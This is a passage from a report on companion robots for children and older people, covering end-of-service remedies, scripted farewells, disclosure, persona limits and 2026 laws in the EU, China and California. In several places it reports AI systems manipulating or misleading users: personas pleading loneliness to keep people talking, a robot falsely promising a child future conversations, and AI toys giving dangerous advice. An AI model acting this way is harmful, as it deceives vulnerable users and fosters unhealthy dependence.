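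If Walter doesn't know that Hugo's model has changed, he may blame himself when Hugo seems distant. A company can spare him this by telling him about the update beforehand and, if possible, letting him return to the old version for a while.

### Four ways to prepare for the end

Suppose the company behind Beth's robot expects to close. It could do four things for her, and they would preserve different parts of what she has.

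| Remedy | What it preserves | What Beth still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to prepare, ask questions and find other company | The robot, on the day it stops |
| Planned goodbye | A last meeting that she can understand and remember | Everything the robot did for her |
| Exportable memory | Their stories and conversations | The voice and manner, unless another robot can reproduce them |
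| Software that runs without the company | The daily routine and much of the character | Technical support, safety updates and perhaps the original model |

Notice is the simplest of these, but a failing company often can't give it. Embodied still expected its funding to arrive shortly before it closed. Money set aside at the time of sale would solve this. If a robot costs $5 a month to run, $15 from the purchase price would pay for three months of service after the company fails, provided that its creditors can't take the money first.

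An exported memory is useful if someone knows what it is for. Walter needs his list of reminders in a form that another device can read. Beth might like a printed book of the stories she made up with her robot. A full transcript, though, would show her parents everything she had confided, including that she hates her new school. It could also tempt an adult to rebuild the character over and over, as the chatbot user did.

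Software that runs without the company preserves the most, and matters most to people who rely on a robot for practical help. But if the home version uses a different language model, Beth's robot may look the same but no longer talk like the friend she knew. Yang and colleagues suggest building robots in layers, with full conversation over the internet, a reduced version on the home network and a few basic functions that need no connection. An advantage they don't mention is that Beth would use the basic version whenever the internet failed, so she would already know what her robot could do without the company.

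None of this will suit everybody. Iris may forget a goodbye by the evening and ask where her robot has gone. Her carers would do better to keep it within reach, even if it no longer responds, and to fill the time with something else she enjoys.

### Whether the robot should say goodbye

A scripted farewell can give a family an occasion to sit down together. The experiment with the robot arm suggests that a gentle ending is less upsetting than an abrupt one, but also that it makes the machine seem more alive. Some robot companies already provide funerals for robots they can't repair, according to work that Oberlender and Erel cite. An adult who holds such a funeral can decide how seriously to take it, but a five-year-old may conclude that something has died.

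The wording of a farewell probably matters more than whether there is one. Futurism's *Blue Screen* (2025) describes a video of a small AI voice gadget, rather than a social robot, saying goodbye to a crying child. It promised that it would miss her and would always be cheering for her, wherever it was. This may have comforted her that evening, but if she believed it, she now thinks she has a friend somewhere who misses her and whom she can't visit.

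A company can keep the warmth and leave out the false parts. Beth's robot could say in its usual voice, "On Friday the company that runs me is closing, and I'll stop talking. It won't hurt, and I won't be lonely. We made up 43 stories together, and your dad can print them for you." This is all true if the records are accurate, and it answers the questions a child is most likely to worry about. Her parents should read it first and be in the room when she hears it.

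The company should also stop the language model from giving unscripted answers that day, or at least add the facts of the closure to its prompt. Otherwise Beth may ask whether they can still talk next week, and the robot may say yes, as Moxie did to Heather.

None of these studies compared different farewells, but a company retiring an old model could do so fairly easily. It could give some families a plain farewell and others one in which the robot says, "I'll miss you." A week later, a researcher would ask the children where the robot is now and how it feels, and ask their parents how the children had slept. If the children who heard "I'll miss you" were no calmer but more of them thought the robot was lonely, there would be no reason to include the line.

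## Disclosure, design limits and law

If Beth's robot tells her on its last day that a company runs it and that it can't feel lonely, she learns something that would have been useful from the first day. Several laws now require companies to tell people about their machines, but they mostly require companies to say that people are talking to a machine, which is what owners least need to be told.

### What a robot can disclose

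*Dignity*, part of HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, defines identity disclosure as making users clearly aware that they are dealing with an artificial system. Walter can see that Hugo is artificial, but he can't see whether the microphone is on while Hugo seems to be asleep, how long the company keeps the recordings, whether an employee is typing the answers, or whether the company has replaced the language model that day.

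Walter and Beth need these facts at different times. Beth should know about the recordings before she tells a secret. Walter should know about the employee when the employee takes over, and about a new model the first time he talks to it. A leaflet in the box reaches only the person who unpacks the robot.

The same guide suggests giving users a way to "lift the curtain" and be reminded of what the robot is. Hugo could have a button for this. When Walter pressed it, the character would stop, and a different voice would tell him what the robot was recording, who was operating it and when its software last changed. People should write this message in advance and let the software fill in the current details, because a language model that answered in character might invent them.

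### Whether reminders change what adults do

Disclosure most affects people who would otherwise be mistaken about what they are talking to. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a person or from voice software with no body. Without disclosure, the software sold as much as experienced staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

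Walter already knows that Hugo is a robot, so he is more like the volunteers who signed up to talk to a chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The warm versions still raised every measure of attachment, including how much people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, also cites research in which people became attached even though they understood that the system was artificial. Reminding Walter that Hugo is a machine probably won't make him less fond of it.

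There is less evidence about robots. In the video study by Winkle and colleagues, the candid Pepper was nearly as likeable as the one that claimed feelings, and people trusted it about as much. This should reassure a company that fears candour will drive customers away, but it also suggests that candour may not make people more careful.

Reminders might also do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that someone who already feels isolated may feel more alone when told that their one source of support isn't human. The claim is plausible, though it rests on argument rather than a trial, and people who talk to a machine for hours are the most likely to see repeated reminders.

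Legislators in China and California have chosen a reminder that appears after two or three hours of continuous use, but none of these studies tested one. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached through short daily conversations, so they would never have seen such a reminder. Beth, who talks to her robot for half an hour a day, wouldn't see one either.

A reminder of the robot's limits would probably be more useful when someone is making a decision. Walter already knows he is talking to a robot, but if he asks about ibuprofen, hearing "I don't have your list of medicines" might make him ring the pharmacist.

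### Limits on the character itself

A company can also restrict what the character does. The most obvious limit is a ban on claims of love or suffering, which would stop Walter from staying at home to spare Hugo's feelings. The loss seems small for most adults, judging by how well people liked the candid Pepper. But about half the people in that study preferred the version that pretended to have feelings, and a ban would take this choice away from people who understand the pretence.

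A ban on personas saying "I love you" may also achieve less than it seems to. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a company that deleted the phrase from a very warm persona could increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues note that growing attachment isn't necessarily a problem, since good human relationships also deepen after the novelty fades. But they add that those relationships bring benefits, and their trial found no lasting benefit from warmth.

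A ban on robots pressuring users to stay is easier to defend. It would stop a robot from trying to keep users talking after they say goodbye. Users would lose little, provided the robot could still encourage them to finish something they had chosen to do, such as Walter's knee exercises.

Session limits would keep long conversations from displacing sleep, homework and card games, but they could also cut someone off at a bad moment. If Beth is telling her robot that a boy hit her when her half-hour runs out, the robot should tell her to go to a parent before it stops. For Walter, who lives alone, a limit could remove his only company on a bad night. The limit should never apply to reminders to take his tablets, so the company would have to separate those from the chat.

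Encouraging users to contact other people could keep the robot from becoming their only confidant. These prompts work best when the user has somebody to turn to. "Why not ring Ruth?" is a good suggestion for Walter, but "Have you talked to a friend?" could hurt a person who has no friends. The robot could suggest a lunch club or a helpline to that person instead. It should stop prompting users who find the prompts annoying and can manage without them.

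If Walter could choose the robot's name and character, he could refuse a childlike persona or a voice he finds servile. But this would make the robot harder for others to supervise. If Beth renames Hugo "Captain Doom" and makes the robot boastful, a visiting carer may not recognise an important change in its behaviour. Users should be able to change the style freely, while the company keeps warnings, limits and emergency behaviour the same throughout.

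### Standards without penalties

British experts drew up five principles of robotics at a 2010 meeting convened by two research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The fourth, an early rule on deceptive robots, states that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The commentary warns that a manufacturer could claim a robot has needs or feelings to get an attached owner to spend more. It allows robots to sometimes give an impression of intelligence, as long as users can find out what they really are. Under this principle, a robot could ask about a user's tomatoes but not plead with the user to renew its subscription.

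BS 8611, a British Standards guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, treats ethical harm much as engineers treat physical danger. Designers identify hazards such as deception, anthropomorphism and over-reliance, estimate how likely and serious the harm is, and try to reduce it. Hugo's designers might list the hazard that Walter stops seeing friends. The method gives them a reason to look for such problems before selling the robot, but any estimate of the risk would be a guess because so little research has followed robot owners for a year.

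IEEE 7001, an engineering standard from 2021, defines measurable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At level 1, users get clear documentation. At level 3, they can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. At level 4, Ruth could ask Hugo what it would tell her father if he asked about ibuprofen. If a language model wrote the reply, though, she should also ask Hugo the ibuprofen question itself several times, because the model's prediction might be wrong.

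These documents carry no penalties of their own. A care home could make them binding by writing a particular IEEE level, or a BS 8611 assessment, into its contract with a supplier.

### The law in December 2026

Four laws matter most for a robot like Hugo.

| Law | Status | Physical robots | Minors | Older people | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans apply since February 2025, disclosure duty since August 2026 | Covered | Ban on harmful exploitation of age | Same ban | No provision |
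| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Probably covered, but never mentioned | No virtual relatives or partners; guardian's consent under 14 | Guidance, prominent warnings and help | Advance notice where possible |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Covered if they meet the definition of a companion chatbot | AI notice and reminders every three hours | No specific provision | No provision |
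| California's SB 867 | Signed in September 2026, applies from January 2027 | Toys only | Bans sale of toys with companion chatbots, for under-16s | No provision | No provision |

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that acts through a robot. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

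Suppose Hugo tells Walter it gets lonely, and Walter skips a card game as a result. The remark is deceptive and changes his decision, but one lost afternoon is probably not significant harm. If Hugo said it every Thursday until Walter had lost touch with his friends, the company would face much greater legal risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, so the bans clearly cover objects in the home.

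Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A company could argue that it is obvious to Walter. The argument would be weaker for his sister Iris, who has dementia. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The Article does not require providers to disclose a human operator. If an employee takes over from the model, a notice that Walter is talking to an AI becomes false, and he may then want to know who is listening.

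Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to tell people which organisation holds their data, why, and for how long. When a product comes with a continuous digital service, a 2019 directive on the sale of goods makes the seller liable for failures of that service for at least two years. If a robot like Moxie stopped working after eight months, a European family might therefore have a claim against the shop that sold it, even if the manufacturer had run out of money.

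### China's rules on humanlike services

China's Interim Measures deal most directly with emotional attachment. They apply to services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm's full Japanese translation, lists text, images, audio and video among the forms such a service can take. A robot that keeps Walter company by talking fits this description, although the Measures never mention robots.

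Chinese lawyers also see robots as part of the same policy. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) discuss the Measures alongside new Chinese standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which address physical safety and responsibility when AI has a body. An official report on the Measures, Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), includes a photograph of a child playing Go with a robot. The photograph has no legal force, but it suggests that nobody thought robots were out of place in the report.

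Providers must not flatter users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, for example by voice, the provider must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This would prohibit the attempts to delay users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

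Providers also have to tell users they are dealing with AI. Under the full text of the rules, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone who uses a service continuously for that long, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links it to users who show signs of dependence. Providers must also give those users prominent notices that AI is producing the content.

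The strictest rules protect minors. A provider may not offer them virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, and needs a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. It must provide a minor mode in which guardians can limit time and spending, receive safety alerts and block particular characters. A robot that called itself Beth's little brother would break the ban. It is unclear from the text whether a robot that called itself her best friend would too.

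For older people, providers must give guidance on healthy use, show safety risks prominently and respond to requests for help. The ban on virtual relatives doesn't cover older people, so a doll with a grandchild's persona, like Hyodol, could still be lawful for an adult in China. The Measures also encourage companies to develop services that help care for children and keep older people company.

China's rules are also the only ones in the table that cover the end of a service. A provider must tell users in advance that it is stopping or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. It must also let users copy and delete their conversations, which would have helped Moxie's owners. But the Measures set no minimum notice period, and a bankrupt company may have little reason to fear the fines. According to Latham & Watkins, the fines reach about $15,000 for serious violations and $30,000 where a violation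 has harmed someone's life or health. The firm also thinks the Measures are unlikely to cover providers based abroad.

### California's chatbot and toy laws

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers AI that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts a stand-alone voice-activated assistant only if the device neither sustains a relationship nor produces responses likely to stir the user's emotions. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, describes the exemption more broadly, as covering stand-alone devices that process voice commands.

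A speaker that sets timers would be exempt, but Hugo almost certainly wouldn't be. The qualities that make a persona stable, such as memory and a familiar manner, therefore help bring a robot under the law. Cases in between will be harder to classify, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that whether repeated interactions count as "sustained" may be open to interpretation.

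An operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Few people would mistake Hugo for a human, so Walter might never get this notice, but someone with one of UBTech's lifelike companions might need it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. It must also maintain a protocol for all users against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

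In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed another chatbot law, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must also assess risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audit reports are confidential, so parents can't use them to compare robots.

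On the same day, Newsom signed SB 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. Wiener's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) mentions AI plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives and pills. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for under-16s to play with. The ban lasts until 1 January 2031, and Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* describes it as a four-year moratorium.

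The ban covers possession only with intent to sell, so a family can keep a toy it already has. But the ban may cause the toy to stop working sooner. A company that pays for its servers out of new sales, as the maker of Hugo does in the earlier example, could run out of money sooner once it can no longer sell in California.

Federal law deals mainly with personal data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before an online service for children under 13 collects personal information, including voice recordings. The law could let Beth's parents refuse the recordings, but it doesn't stop a toy from telling her that it loves her.

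### One robot for Beth and Walter

Suppose Walter moves in with Beth, who is eight, and her family, and brings Hugo, which now talks to both of them. The table shows how the main rules would apply to Hugo's persona in each place. "Unaddressed" means the law has no specific rule on that feature, although a general ban might still apply if the feature caused serious harm.

| Feature | EU AI Act | China's Measures | California's SB 243 |
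|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, voice and manner every day | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Memories of earlier conversations | Allowed, subject to data law | Allowed, with options to copy and delete | Allowed |
| "I missed you" | Unaddressed | Restricted if it fosters harmful dependence | Unaddressed |
| "Don't go, I'll be lonely" | Restricted if significant harm is likely | Banned if it obstructs a request to leave | Unaddressed |
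| Playing Beth's little brother | Unaddressed | Banned | Unaddressed |
| Three hours of continuous talk | Unaddressed | Reminder to either user after two hours | Reminder to Beth |
| A new language model overnight | Unaddressed | Safety assessment if it changes the service significantly | Unaddressed |

All three laws allow Hugo to keep a constant character. Following their different rules for Beth and Walter is harder, because Hugo may not know which of them is speaking. California's duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, whereas China requires providers to take effective measures to identify minors. If Walter asks Hugo for a story while Beth is sitting on his lap, voice recognition will identify Walter and miss Beth.

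The company could give Hugo one character suitable for both Beth and Walter, and vary only the controls. Hugo would never plead, claim to suffer or pretend to be a relative with either of them. Beth would need a parent's consent and have a time limit, and her parents would receive alerts. Walter would have none of these controls. Their records should be separate, because Beth's parents should not see what Walter says about his debts. Walter would lose a few affectionate lines, but he would keep the voice, the jokes and the questions about his tomatoes.

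Whether California's toy ban applies to Hugo would depend on how the company sells it. A robot designed and advertised as a companion for older people isn't a toy just because Beth plays hide-and-seek with it. But if the advertisements showed her playing with it, the company might have marketed it for play by children, and selling it in California from January would be risky. The ban is more likely to cover Beth's own robot, since its maker sold it as a child's friend. The maker could call it educational, but a court might still decide that children use it in play.

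Even a company that obeyed all these rules could replace Hugo's language model without telling the family. China might require it to send an assessment to the regulator, but the Measures don't require it to notify Walter. Ruth could ask the company to promise in the contract to announce any change of model and to name any human operator when they take over. If it refused, she would know to check Hugo's advice about medicines more often.
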